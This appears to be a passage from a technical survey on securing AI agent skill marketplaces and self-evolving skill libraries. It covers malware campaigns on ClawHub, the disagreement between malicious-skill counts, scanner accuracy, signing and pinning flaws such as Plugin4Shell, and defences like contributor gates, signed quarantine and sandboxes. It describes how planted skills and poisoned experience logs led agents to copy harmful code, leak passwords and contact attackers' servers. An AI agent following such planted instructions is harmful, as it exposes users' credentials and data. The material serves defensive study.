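Neither study covered OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, where attackers were very active in early 2026. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that the service had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by 2 February and found hundreds with malicious characteristics. One publisher released 314 malicious skills disguised as finance trackers, social media tools and the like. Their set-up instructions included downloading and running an outside program. On Macs, this program was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

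Researchers call the wave of attacks on ClawHub ClawHavoc. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a study of skill auditing, cites a Cisco report on it from March.

The skill VirusTotal used as its example contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it, although sixteen flagged the Mac program it led to. Antivirus software looks for malware inside a file, but this skill's instructions sent people elsewhere to get it.

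OpenClaw's team responded by partnering with VirusTotal to scan skills, according to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*. Penligent notes that OpenClaw also warned that a clean scan cannot rule out every abuse written in ordinary language. *MalSkills* (2026) supports that warning. Its detector searched about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and the researchers confirmed 400 as malicious. They found 262 of these in ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, whose operators say they already run security checks.

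Malicious OpenClaw skills were still in the news in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, reports a count by the security company Acronis. The count may include skills from the winter, so it does not show that the attacks had grown.

### Why the counts disagree

Security companies have published other totals. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) covers 3,984 skills, drawn from ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. The antivirus company ESET examined far more, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills that people and organisations submitted to the service.

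| Who counted | Skills examined | Source of the skills | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | At least one weakness | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | Malice seen in a test run and confirmed by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | ClawHub, top 100 of skills.sh | Malice confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
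| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Seven registries | Malice confirmed by hand | 400 (about 0.3%) |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Agent marketplaces | Malice, by ESET's own analysis | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 | Submissions | Malice, by VirusTotal's own analysis | 6,637 (18.5%) |

VirusTotal's 18.5 percent is so high partly because people often submit files they already suspect, so the rate applies to the skills VirusTotal receives and not to any marketplace. The collection is more useful for learning what malicious skills look like. In 62 percent of the malicious skills, VirusTotal found no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language.

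Snyk's percentage needs care for a different reason. Its researchers counted every copy of a malicious skill separately, so the 76 include duplicates. The total is also incomplete, because they did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.

Copies matter because a few attackers produce most of the malicious skills. One attacker produced 54.1 percent of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they came largely from a few big campaigns. A registry's rate of malicious skills can double or halve depending on whether one prolific publisher was active that month.

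Several of these organisations also sell security products, which gives them a reason to prefer alarming numbers. VirusTotal published its February count while announcing a feature that scans skills, and Zenity (2026) announced dozens of malicious skills alongside a free scanning service. Snyk also sells a scanner, but it published a cautious figure. Academic researchers usually have their own detector to promote.

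Commercial interest may have more influence on which numbers people repeat. When NVIDIA released its scanner SkillSpector in September, Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, attributed to the company the figures that a quarter of skills had vulnerabilities and one in twenty showed likely malicious intent. These probably come from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who reported 26.1 and 5.2 percent. The one-in-twenty figure no longer came with its most important qualification, that a hand review found clear malice in only 23 of the 87 riskiest skills.

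A count of malicious skills also leaves out skills that are risky without being malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skill versions, in which Koc and colleagues observed that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it gives the agent too much authority. Conversely, a skill that needs dangerous powers may be legitimate.

### Four ways to examine a skill

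Code scanners compare a skill's files with a list of suspicious patterns, such as reading a password file or running a program straight after downloading it. They are fast and give the same answer every time. Some also search SKILL.md for particular phrases. But matching patterns does not show what a skill is for, and a backup tool may read and send the same files as a skill that steals data. Code scanners also mainly check executable code, while many attacks are in SKILL.md. Of the harmful elements that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in their 157 skills, 84.2 percent were in SKILL.md files and 8.5 percent were in executable code.

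A text classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to recognise one kind of text, such as an attempt to override an agent's instructions. It can flag a suspicious sentence that matches no fixed rule. Such a classifier is likely to raise many false alarms, because an ordinary SKILL.md file also consists of instructions to a model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used both a code scanner and classifiers as a first stage, and the two rarely flagged the same skills. Of 12,847 flagged skills, the code scanner alone picked out 90.1 percent, the classifiers alone 8.9 percent, and both 1 percent. An operator who uses only one method therefore misses the skills that only the other would flag.

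A model judge is a large language model that reads the whole skill and gives a verdict. It can compare a skill's description with what the skill does, which is how VirusTotal caught the set-up instructions that antivirus engines had missed. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' test, adding a judge to the rules raised the share of alarms that were correct from 71.4 to 86.7 percent. It also lowered the share of weak skills caught from 91.2 to 82.5 percent, because the judge wrongly cleared some of them.

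Judges are less consistent than rules. When the researchers ran their judge three times on the same skills, 94.5 percent of the verdicts were identical, and rewording the question reduced agreement to 91 percent. The choice of model can matter much more, as it did when Ning and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with two models. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, which may be written to influence the verdict.

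The fourth method is to run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no real damage, and record what happens. If the skill sends a fake password to an unknown address, a reviewer no longer has to guess what the code is for. However, a sandbox shows only what happened in that run. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, but on Linux machines, so malware built for Windows or Macs might have done nothing.

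Published detection rates also depend heavily on the test. Liu, Wang and colleagues got their 91.2 percent rate with rules built on a tool called skill-security-scan. In *MalSkillBench*, a scanner of the same name caught 8.7 percent of malicious skills. The first test targeted security weaknesses, while *MalSkillBench* targeted malicious skills and added artificial samples to cover attacks that are rare in public registries. Buyers should ask what a scanner's advertised rate measures.

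### The detectors in the EVOMAL experiment

Wu and colleagues tested four detectors on the 8 planted and 232 harmless skills from their copying experiments, and on the skills that agents wrote after reading the planted ones.

| Detector | Planted skills caught | Harmless library skills flagged | Agent-written harmful skills caught | Agent-written harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known bad names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
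| Code scanner (Bandit) | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| The same scanner after a one-line edit to the harmful code | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier (Llama Guard) | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Injection classifier (Prompt Guard) | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The code scanner Bandit caught all eight planted skills at first, but only two after a small edit that left them harmful (second row). Because all eight contained the same harmful code, the result shows that one detection was fragile. It doesn't measure how often Bandit would miss malware in a more varied collection.

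The injection classifier did worse on the agents' own skills than its 11 percent suggests. It flagged harmless skills about four times as often as harmful ones, so a skill it passed was more likely to be harmful than one it flagged. The copies had evidently lost whatever triggered the classifier in the originals.

The experiment did not include a sandbox or a large model as judge. A sandbox with fake passwords would probably have done better, because nearly all the harmful copies ran their code immediately and tried to contact an outside address.

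### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of skills is malicious, and a scanner flags a fraction $r$ of the malicious skills and $f$ of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged skill really is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the EVOMAL library, the injection classifier flagged all 8 planted skills and 47 percent of the 232 harmless ones, or about 109, so 7 percent of its alarms were correct. A reviewer would have to read the 117 flagged skills, out of 240, to find the 8, while reading 117 at random would turn up about 4. Reading the flagged skills would take 29 to 59 hours at the 15 to 30 minutes per skill that Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers took, which a company might accept once for an important library.

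Scanning a public registry is much harder because malicious skills are so rare. If a scanner detected 90 percent of the 157 malicious skills among 98,380 and had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it would find about 141 malicious skills and flag about 4,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 3 percent of its alarms would be correct, and checking every alarm by hand would take between 1,260 and 2,530 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14 percent.

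At VirusTotal, where 6,637 of 35,878 submitted skills were malicious, about 80 percent of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Benchmarks can also make a scanner look more accurate than it would be on a registry, since roughly half of *MalSkillBench*'s samples are malicious. Sentry Skill Scanner, the best of the three scanners tested on it, caught 98.4 percent of the malicious samples, and 80.5 percent of its alarms were correct. Its error counts imply that it flagged about 23 percent of the harmless skills. At that rate, it would raise about 23,000 false alarms among the 98,380 registry skills, and less than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. The benchmark's harmless skills may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, in which case a larger share of its alarms on the registry would be correct.

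When Churchill tried SkillSpector without its optional model judge, the scanner flagged 39 of 53 skills and advised against installing 15. Almost all of those 15 were official plugins from the companies whose tools Churchill was using. This is one small collection, but a user who gets such false alarms about official software will soon start ignoring the scanner's advice.

Running several checks in sequence reduces the problem because each one leaves a smaller and more suspicious group for the next. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, 3.7 percent of the skills sent to the sandbox proved malicious, compared with 20.6 percent of those then sent on to human reviewers. Rules cost almost nothing to run on each skill, so they can go first, and people should review only what remains.

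### Skills that no registry receives

Registry scans do not cover the skills that agents write for themselves. Wu and colleagues express the consequence as a theorem about any check that looks only at submitted skills and at calls to them by name. Once such a check has let a planted skill through and the agent has retrieved it,

$$P(\text{copied} \mid \text{retrieved, with the check}) = P(\text{copied} \mid \text{retrieved, without it}).$$

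The result is almost true by definition, since a check cannot flag a skill it never scans. It is still useful because it shows that screening uploads can help only by making agents less likely to retrieve a planted skill. In the experiment, a list naming every planted skill caught none of the 275 harmful skills that agents later wrote.

An operator can also scan each skill the agent writes before admitting it to the library. The last two columns of the EVOMAL results show how such scans perform. Bandit caught 85 percent of the harmful skills before the edit to the planted code and 7 percent after it. It also flagged 19 percent of the agents' harmless skills, so it would hold up about one in five new skills even for an agent that nobody was attacking. When skills are distilled from experience records, the SkillJack results are a reason to scan those records too.

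Scanning also misses changes made to linked web pages after the scan. For example, AIR's demonstration skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA before its linked page changed, according to Constantin (2026) in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

### Scanning as a first filter

Scanning is still worth doing, mainly because it takes little computing time and most attackers are not very careful. Liu, Chen and colleagues processed all 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one server, or less than three seconds per skill, and the registries removed all 157 skills the researchers reported. Only 1.4 percent of VirusTotal's malicious skills hid their harmful content from a person reading the files. When attackers upload hundreds of similar skills from one account, catching one can expose the rest.

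Low false-alarm rates also seem achievable. The *MalSkills* detector flagged 620 skills, of which 220 were harmless. These false alarms were about 0.15 percent of the harmless skills it examined, close to the rate at which half of a registry's alarms would be correct. Nobody has reviewed the roughly 149,000 skills it did not flag, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

An operator can use scan results to decide which skills a person reviews first. Automatic rejection makes sense only for rules that almost never flag a legitimate skill, and other suspicious skills can wait for review.

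A clean result lowers the risk without removing it. In the example with 90 percent detection, about 16 malicious skills would remain among some 93,000 unflagged ones, or 1 in 6,000, compared with 1 in 630 before the scan. That tenfold improvement assumes attackers upload the same kinds of malware that the scanner's makers tested. Many of these scanners are free, so a more patient attacker can run them first and publish only a skill that passes.

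## Provenance controls: signing, pinning, lineage and quarantine

A scan covers a skill's files as they were on the day of the scan. The agent may later run different files if the author changes them or someone swaps them on the way to the user. Provenance controls let an operator check whether the files are the ones a reviewer saw, who released them, and what went into making them.

### From a hash to a build attestation

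Suppose a reviewer approves a public skill for exporting invoices, then records the hash of its folder. If the agent's copy later has the same hash, it is identical to the approved version, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. A match does not show who made the files, and an attacker who can change both the folder and the recorded hash can still make them match.

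A signature ties the hash to a publisher's secret key, so an attacker needs that key as well as access to the files. A signature made with a stolen key is still valid, as is the signature on an old version with a known security hole, which an attacker may want users to keep installing.

A transparency log is a public list of signatures that anyone can add to, but nobody can remove an entry without being detected. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, covers the whole list. To prove that an entry is in a list of $n$, the log supplies only about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that today's list contains yesterday's unchanged. A publisher who monitors the log can therefore discover signatures they did not make. The log also accepts signatures made with stolen keys, so it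 helps only if someone monitors it.

A build attestation is a signed statement from the machine that turned source code into a release. It names the release's hash, the exact source and the build process. Attestations would have helped against the XZ backdoor, whose activating code was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository. If Linux distributions had accepted only releases with an attested build from that repository, the backdoor's author, Jia Tan, would have had to put the code there, where other people could read it.

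### Four systems that put these to work

Sigstore is a free signing service that lets developers sign software without keeping a long-lived secret key. A developer logs in through an existing account, or an automated build presents a token from the service that runs it. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a new key to that identity. The developer or build signs the release, the signature goes into a public log, and the software discards the key. Users later check the certificate, the signature and the log entry. The log entry shows that the release was signed while the certificate was valid. Discarding the key prevents its later theft, but anyone who takes over the account or the build can still sign as its owner.

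in-toto, which Torres-Arias and colleagues introduced in 2019, covers a whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one and which outputs feed into which inputs. Each person or machine then signs a record of the hashes that went in and came out. If the plan sends the output of testing straight to packaging, a verifier checks that

$$\text{outputs}_{\text{test}} = \text{inputs}_{\text{package}}.$$

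A file that somebody altered between the two steps breaks this equality.

The SLSA framework grades the build process. At build level 1, the project provides a record of how it built the release. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key away from the project's build steps, so that a malicious step cannot forge the record.

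The Update Framework protects delivery by using separate keys for separate jobs: naming the other keys, listing the approved files, fixing which lists belong together, and confirming at short intervals that the lists are current. A project can require several people to sign for the most important jobs and keep those keys offline. The user's software rejects lists that have expired or are older than ones it has already seen, so an attacker who controls only the download server can't keep users on an old version for long. This would suit a pooled library such as SkillClaw's, which sends skills to every user each morning.

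These systems establish where a file came from, whether anyone has changed it and whether it is current, but not whether its content is safe.

The infected keyv release that started the ChainDrop worm had a fully accurate attestation, because the release came from the project's own source and build process. The attestation later led investigators to the exact change. An installer could also refuse any version that lacks an attestation when earlier versions had one. That rule would not have stopped the keyv release, but it could stop some releases that a worm publishes directly with a stolen token.

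### Plugin4Shell

A pin works only if the installer checks that what it received matches what it requested. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that four popular coding agents did not make this check.

The agents install plugins, bundles that can contain skills, from marketplaces. A marketplace can pin each plugin to one commit, a saved state of its repository identified by a 40-character hash. A reviewer reads the code at that commit, and the agent should install only that code. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the agents install different code while they still reported the approved pin.

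The rule that a pin should enforce is

$$\text{install } x \text{ only if } H(x) = h_{\text{pin}}.$$

The repair is to identify the code that has actually arrived and stop if it does not match. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, puts this at one line of code. The flaw nevertheless appeared in products from four companies, and their progress in fixing it varied:

| Agent | State of the fix | What the vendor published |
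|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June | Release notes that do not mention it |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed this on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | Google's confirmation went to AIR, on 4 August |

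Most of these details come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages. AIR told all four vendors about the flaw in June. By 18 September, none had issued a security advisory, and the flaw had no number in the public vulnerability database. Users who relied on release notes to decide when to update Claude Code would have had no reason to treat the update as urgent.

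AIR sells a plugin marketplace and says its own customers were unaffected, so it benefits from alarm about the flaw. The Codex changelog is good evidence that the flaw was real, since OpenAI wrote it. The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline refers to agents that were vulnerable, not to actual victims. An attacker also needed control of a plugin's repository, but maintainer takeovers show that this is realistic.

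GitHub's release notes for version 1.0.70-0 of the Copilot command-line tool list pinning a plugin to an exact commit as a new feature. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation says that later changes to its repository do not affect a pinned plugin. A company using Copilot could have pinned its plugins exactly as GitHub described and still received unreviewed code.

AIR points out that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's machine resolves a pin to files. Until an agent has the fix, its users can reduce the risk by limiting who may add plugin sources and by checking who controls the repositories behind their pins.

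### What a correct pin leaves open

Only a reference to an exact commit or hash pins a component's code. A branch name, such as "main", can look like a pin, but it points to whatever code is newest. Red Hat (2026) warns that when a project refers to a component this way, every automated run executes the branch's current contents.

Even an exact pin covers only the files it points to. Many plugins also connect the agent to a remote server that provides extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Red Hat notes that the server's owner can change what the server returns without a commit or review. The plugin's hash will still match, just as the hash of AIR's test skill did after AIR changed the page the skill linked to. An operator can run a reviewed copy of the server or treat everything it returns as untrusted.

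Pinning also delays fixes, so a pinned skill can go stale. The operator needs a person or program to watch for new versions that patch security holes, and someone has to review each version before moving the pin.

### A true signature on a poisoned skill

In a self-evolving system, the account that runs the evolver can sign each finished skill file, and other machines then reject any unsigned file. This stops outsiders from adding their own files to the library, but it doesn't protect against poisoned experience records, because the account signs whatever the evolver writes.

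Chen and colleagues write that "Authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance." Ordinary build attestations are little help here. They can list a program's source files, which a reviewer can read to see what the program will do. But the evolver's inputs are logs, and the relation between thirty logs and one new sentence in a SKILL.md file is open to interpretation.

Chen and colleagues therefore want skill lineage to preserve more than a software build record does. They want it to include the records that support a change, the records that contradict it, the groups of contributors behind those records, the evolver's version and the exact difference between the old and new skills. Because models can copy from retrieved skills, there is also reason to record every older skill and outside document that was in the model's context while it wrote.

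Here is an invented entry for a pooled system in which several firms share an accounts skill:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill | clean-supplier-sheet, proposed version 7, with its hash and the hash of version 6 |
| Exact change | Two instructions added: convert foreign amounts before adding totals; take exchange rates from a named website |
| Supporting records | Five session logs, each with its date and hash |
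| Contradicting records | One log in which the user rejected the converted totals |
| Contributors | Four accounts: two at firm A, one at firm B, one at firm C |
| Skill version in use | Version 6 in all five supporting sessions |
| Other material read | Two older skills and one web page, with the hash of each |
| Model and pipeline | Model name and version; pipeline version; hash of the evolver's instructions and settings |
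| Tests | Forty spreadsheet tasks passed, with network access off |
| Approver and decision | M. Okafor, 3 March: rejected, because the website appears only in firm A's logs |

Okafor would have learned little from the finished skill alone, because both instructions are plausible and the tests passed. She opened the five logs and found that all of them supported converting the currencies, but only the two from firm A used that website. The evolver had merged a well-supported lesson with a poorly supported one. It can now propose a version that takes the rates from a source the firms already trust, with its own hash and entry.

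The pipeline's software should write these entries, not the model. A model asked why it added a line may give a plausible but wrong answer, and poisoned text in its context could influence that answer. The software can record with certainty what the model read, but it cannot determine which item caused a particular line.

Lineage therefore tends to include too much. Let $I(s)$ be everything in the model's context when it wrote skill $s$. The possible ancestors of $s$ are

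$$A(s) = I(s) \cup \bigcup_{s' \in I(s)} A(s'),$$

where only skills have ancestors of their own. If the agent reads five older skills each time it writes one, a skill can have up to $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$ ancestors within three generations. In a library of a few hundred skills, almost everything may soon descend from almost everything else. The records are still worth keeping, because an operator needs them to find the descendants of a bad skill, but a reviewer will usually have to compare the texts as well.

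Session logs also raise a privacy problem because they contain users' files and requests, which a firm may have to delete after a time. If the operator keeps only a log's hash, a reviewer can use it to verify a surviving copy but cannot recover a deleted log from it. The entry should at least preserve the contributor, the date and the passage that supported the change, if the firm is allowed to keep them.

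### Counting contributors instead of records

Two or three matching records were often enough to poison a skill in the PoisonedEvolution experiments, because the evolver treated repetition as evidence. Chen and colleagues tried a gate that checks where the repetition comes from. Before a lesson could enter a skill, at least three users from three separate clusters had to support it. The gate also rejected lessons dominated by one source and penalized lessons whose supporting records had very similar wording.

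They tested the gate on the version of the attack that made a skill leak data, with three of the 30 records in each batch coming from the attacker. The gate blocked the malicious lesson in all 25 trials, whereas without it the evolver had written the behaviour into the skill every time. The gate accepted the one harmless lesson they tried, which had support from five varied sessions.

The gate requires records from three clusters, and all of the attacker's came from one, so the 25 successes confirm little more than that the rule works as written. They don't show how well a real service could sort users into clusters, because the experiment took the grouping as given. The single acceptance of a harmless lesson is very weak evidence that the gate usually accepts such lessons, since a gate that accepted only 5 percent of them would produce this result one time in twenty.

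The gate's main weakness, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is coordinated accounts. A person who controls several seemingly unrelated accounts can imitate independent support. The gate therefore gives more protection when accounts are harder to get. It would give little on a service with free, anonymous registration and considerably more in a pool of companies that have each signed a contract.

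The gate also blocks some lessons from honest users. If only one firm in the pool handles Japanese invoices, its agent's lessons about them will never have three independent supporters. The operator could let the firm keep such a skill for its own use, where a bad lesson can harm only the firm whose records produced it.

The example entry records the skill version in use because agents that follow a skill produce logs that seem to confirm it. If an agent was already following an instruction during a session, that session should not count as new evidence for the instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest running tasks without the candidate skill to see whether the behaviour still appears, but they have not tested this.

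### EVOMAL's signed quarantine

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter rule for agents that copy harmful code from retrieved skills. They divide the library into two parts. A curator, either a person or a team, signs every skill in the part the agent can search. Everything the agent writes goes into quarantine, which the agent cannot search.

This rule applies to every skill the search is about to return, regardless of who wrote it, whereas a list of trusted publishers checks only the skills that outsiders submit.

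Wu and colleagues prove that, under this rule, harmful copies cannot produce more copies. If $s'$ is a harmful skill that the agent has written, and $R(x, L_t)$ is the set of skills a search returns for a later task $x$, then

$$\Pr[s' \in R(x, L_t)] \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

The right-hand side is the chance of forging a signature, which becomes negligible as the security setting $\lambda$ (in effect, the key length) increases. The proof relies on searches excluding any copy without a valid signature. A copy can have a valid signature only if the agent forged it, which is practically impossible, or if the copy is identical to a skill the curator has already signed. In the second case, the curator's log still points to the original, so the search returns the original.

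The result does not depend on which model the agent uses or how the attacker disguises the code. It does depend on five assumptions:

- Searches return only skills that appear in the curator's log and carry a valid signature over the entire record, including the name and description.
- The agent cannot use the curator's key, add to the log or persuade the curator to sign its skills.
- Skills the agent has written stay in quarantine for the whole period.
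- Any planted skill in the searchable part is there already, through a mistake or a break-in that the theorem does not try to prevent.
- No other route brings quarantined text back to the model, such as error messages, memory summaries or earlier prompts.

The signature has to cover the skill's description as well as its code, because the description determines which tasks retrieve the skill. If the curator signed only the code, somebody could change the description so that agents retrieve an approved skill for the wrong tasks. Keeping agents away from quarantined skills may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. A coding agent that can search the whole disk may open the quarantined folder, so the operator has to block its access to that folder.

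Because of the fourth assumption, the gate stops spread but not a first compromise. Suppose the curator signs a planted skill by mistake. The agent can retrieve it, copy its harmful lines into a new tool and run that tool in the same task. The new tool then goes into quarantine, but the passwords have already leaked. This can happen on every task that retrieves the planted skill, so the gate would not lower the copying rates in the main EVOMAL test. It would stop the copies from producing more copies, so removing the planted skills would end the infection, even with a model such as Qwen3-Coder-Next.

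A library that never releases anything from quarantine has stopped learning. Any practical version needs a curator who promotes good skills, and Wu and colleagues accept that this replaces their guarantee with the curator's error rate. Their own formula for spread gives an idea of how good the curator has to be. If each harmful skill would otherwise lead to $\rho$ new ones per round, and the curator wrongly approves a fraction $m$ of those, the new rate is $m\rho$. The infection tends to die out when

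$$m < \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

The formula's highest value for any model was 7.33, which overstated the actual growth. Even at that value, a curator who caught 87 percent of harmful skills would be good enough. The weak point in this calculation is that it treats each decision as independent. Copies of the same code resemble one another, so a curator who misses one may well miss them all.

Wu and colleagues suggest that operators without a curator add a four-line warning to the agent's system prompt, telling it to distrust demands to copy code unchanged. In their main tests, this cut the share of tasks that added a harmful skill to at most 1.8 percent for every model, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The warning is easy to add and worth having, but it relies on the model following it. It also targets skills that encourage copying, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes copied harmful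 code that came without any encouragement.

### Trust levels for skills

An operator can use several levels of trust for skills rather than just trusted and untrusted. A new skill might start in quarantine and become available to the user whose work produced it once it passes automatic tests. It could then be released to one team after a person has reviewed it, and to everyone after some weeks of monitored use. A trust level, like a track record, should apply to only one exact version of a skill.

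Levels also have to take dependencies into account. If $t(s)$ is the level of skill $s$ and $D(s)$ is the set of skills and packages it calls, then a sensible rule is

$$t(s) \le \min_{d \in D(s)} t(d).$$

Otherwise a thoroughly reviewed skill could hand its work to one that nobody has read.

SkillFortify, a 2026 research framework, combines several of these ideas. It analyses a skill's code and instructions, records exact versions in a lock file and computes a trust score. Its main evaluation used a benchmark of 540 skills to measure how well the analysis separates malicious skills from harmless ones. This does not show whether a trust score would help operators make better decisions.

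Commercial products have begun with simpler controls. In November 2026 GitHub gave company administrators a setting to block skills and several other kinds of add-on in Copilot unless they come from plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This gives a company one place to control which add-ons Copilot can use. It also makes the security of the plugins more important, so a company that relies on the setting should first find out whether its version of Copilot verifies pinned commits.

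These controls have very different kinds of support. Package registries already use signatures and build attestations widely. Coding agents have pinning, though two of the four agents that AIR examined had no fix for the flaw. The contributor gate has been tested in a small pilot. Signed quarantine is supported by a proof, but any ordinary agent would need extra work to meet the proof's assumptions.

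### What review costs

Quarantine makes a self-evolving agent less useful because it withholds what the agent has learned. In the EVOMAL experiments, the agent was told to write a tool for each of 153 tasks. Human reviewers in the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues took 15 to 30 minutes per skill, and at that rate reading all 153 tools would take between 38 and 77 hours. Few operators would pay for that, and a reviewer with that many to read would probably start approving skills without reading them.

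Holding a skill for review also loses time, though the amount varies widely. If a skill saves $b$ minutes per use and the agent would use it $u$ times a day, holding it for $d$ days loses $b \cdot u \cdot d$ minutes. A three-day wait for a skill that saves five minutes four times a day loses an hour, which is more than the review takes. If the agent would use that skill only once a month, the same wait loses about half a minute. The review then takes more time than the delay loses, and the skill may not be worth reviewing at all.

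An operator can shorten the review queue by measuring demand for quarantined skills. The search software can count how often each skill would have matched a task, without showing it to the model. The reviewer can then start with the skills in greatest demand, and skills that nobody needs can expire without review. Popularity should decide only the order of review, because an attacker can write a description that matches many tasks.

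The operator can also vary the depth of review. A correction to a column name in a spreadsheet skill needs less attention than a new web address, an installation command or access to a password. Software can flag many of these riskier changes by comparing the old version with the new, and the lineage entry gives the reviewer the logs behind them. This saves time only if the sorting is reliable, and a harmful rule in ordinary language, like those in the SkillPoison experiments, may contain none of these warning signs and pass as a minor correction.

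## Limiting what a skill can do, and cleaning up after a compromise

A harmful skill that passes review enters the library with a valid signature and a full lineage entry. The damage it can do depends on which files, networks and passwords the agent can use. An operator can limit that access in advance and plan how to clean up if the limits fail.

### Permissions for each skill

The accounts agent's spreadsheet skill needs to read one folder and write to another. It doesn't need internet access or the company's bank login. If the agent can't use either while following the skill, a harmful version could still ruin the spreadsheets but couldn't send them to a stranger.

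Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes that every skill come with a signed list of the permissions it needs. The program that runs the agent would refuse any request outside the list. If $D$ is the list and $\Pi(\tau)$ is the set of permissions that the agent and the skill's scripts try to use in session $\tau$, the aim is

$$\Pi(\tau) \subseteq D.$$

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) explains that an operator can check a skill's scripts in advance with an analysis program, which reads them without running them and lists every permission they might use. Nobody can work out from the skill's written instructions everything a model might do after reading them, so each action needs to be checked as the agent attempts it. Metere develops software based on these ideas, and the first paper only sketches how to test them against attacks.

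A skill can do harm even when it uses only the permissions on its list. A skill that emails invoices needs permission to send email, and a poisoned version can use that permission to send customers the wrong bank details. Limiting the permission to known customers' addresses would keep strangers from receiving the invoices, but customers would still receive the wrong bank details.

Claude Code's controls for individual skills are weaker than their names suggest. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, an allowed-tools field in a skill's header lets the agent use the listed tools without asking, but every other tool stays available. The skill's author writes the header and can therefore widen the skill's access.

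Another field, disallowed-tools, does remove tools, but only until the user's next message. The skill's instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session, so the agent may still follow them after the restriction ends. To make the limit last, the operator has to block the tool for all skills in the permission settings.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A permission check made before a command runs can miss what the command does later. A sandbox enforced by the operating system restricts the command throughout its run, along with any programs the command starts. The table compares the defaults of two coding agents, based on Anthropic's current documentation and an older version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from around June 2026.

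| Default | Claude Code | Codex on a user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | No sites until the user or an automatic reviewer approves them | Off |
| Folders that sandboxed commands cannot change | Include .claude/skills | Include .agents and .codex |
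| Who reviews requests for more access | A second model, in new interactive sessions | The user |

Claude Code's sandbox has gaps even when a user turns it on. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file tools and any MCP servers run outside it. Sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

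Protecting the skill folder should stop a skill from using a shell command to rewrite other skills, as some of the SkillHarm attacks require. But a self-evolving agent needs some way to save skills. Claude Code's /verify command, which checks that a code change works, can record the steps that worked as a new skill for later runs and other agents. If this skill is saved at the top level of a project, it replaces the built-in /verify. An operator who lets agents save skills should quarantine each new skill before agents can use it.

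Network limits are most useful against theft because they can block data as it leaves, whereas a filter applied when skills are saved can act too late. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that rejected harmful skills just before the agent saved them. It kept all of them out of the library, but on 49 of 153 tasks the harmful code had already contacted the attacker's address, because the agent ran its new code before saving it.

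OpenAI lets its own Codex agents reach expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But data can still leave through an approved destination. Anthropic warns that this may happen if users allow a site as broad as github.com, where anyone can have an account. By default, Claude Code's sandbox checks the name of the site a command tries to reach but doesn't inspect the encrypted contents.

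### Keeping credentials away from the agent

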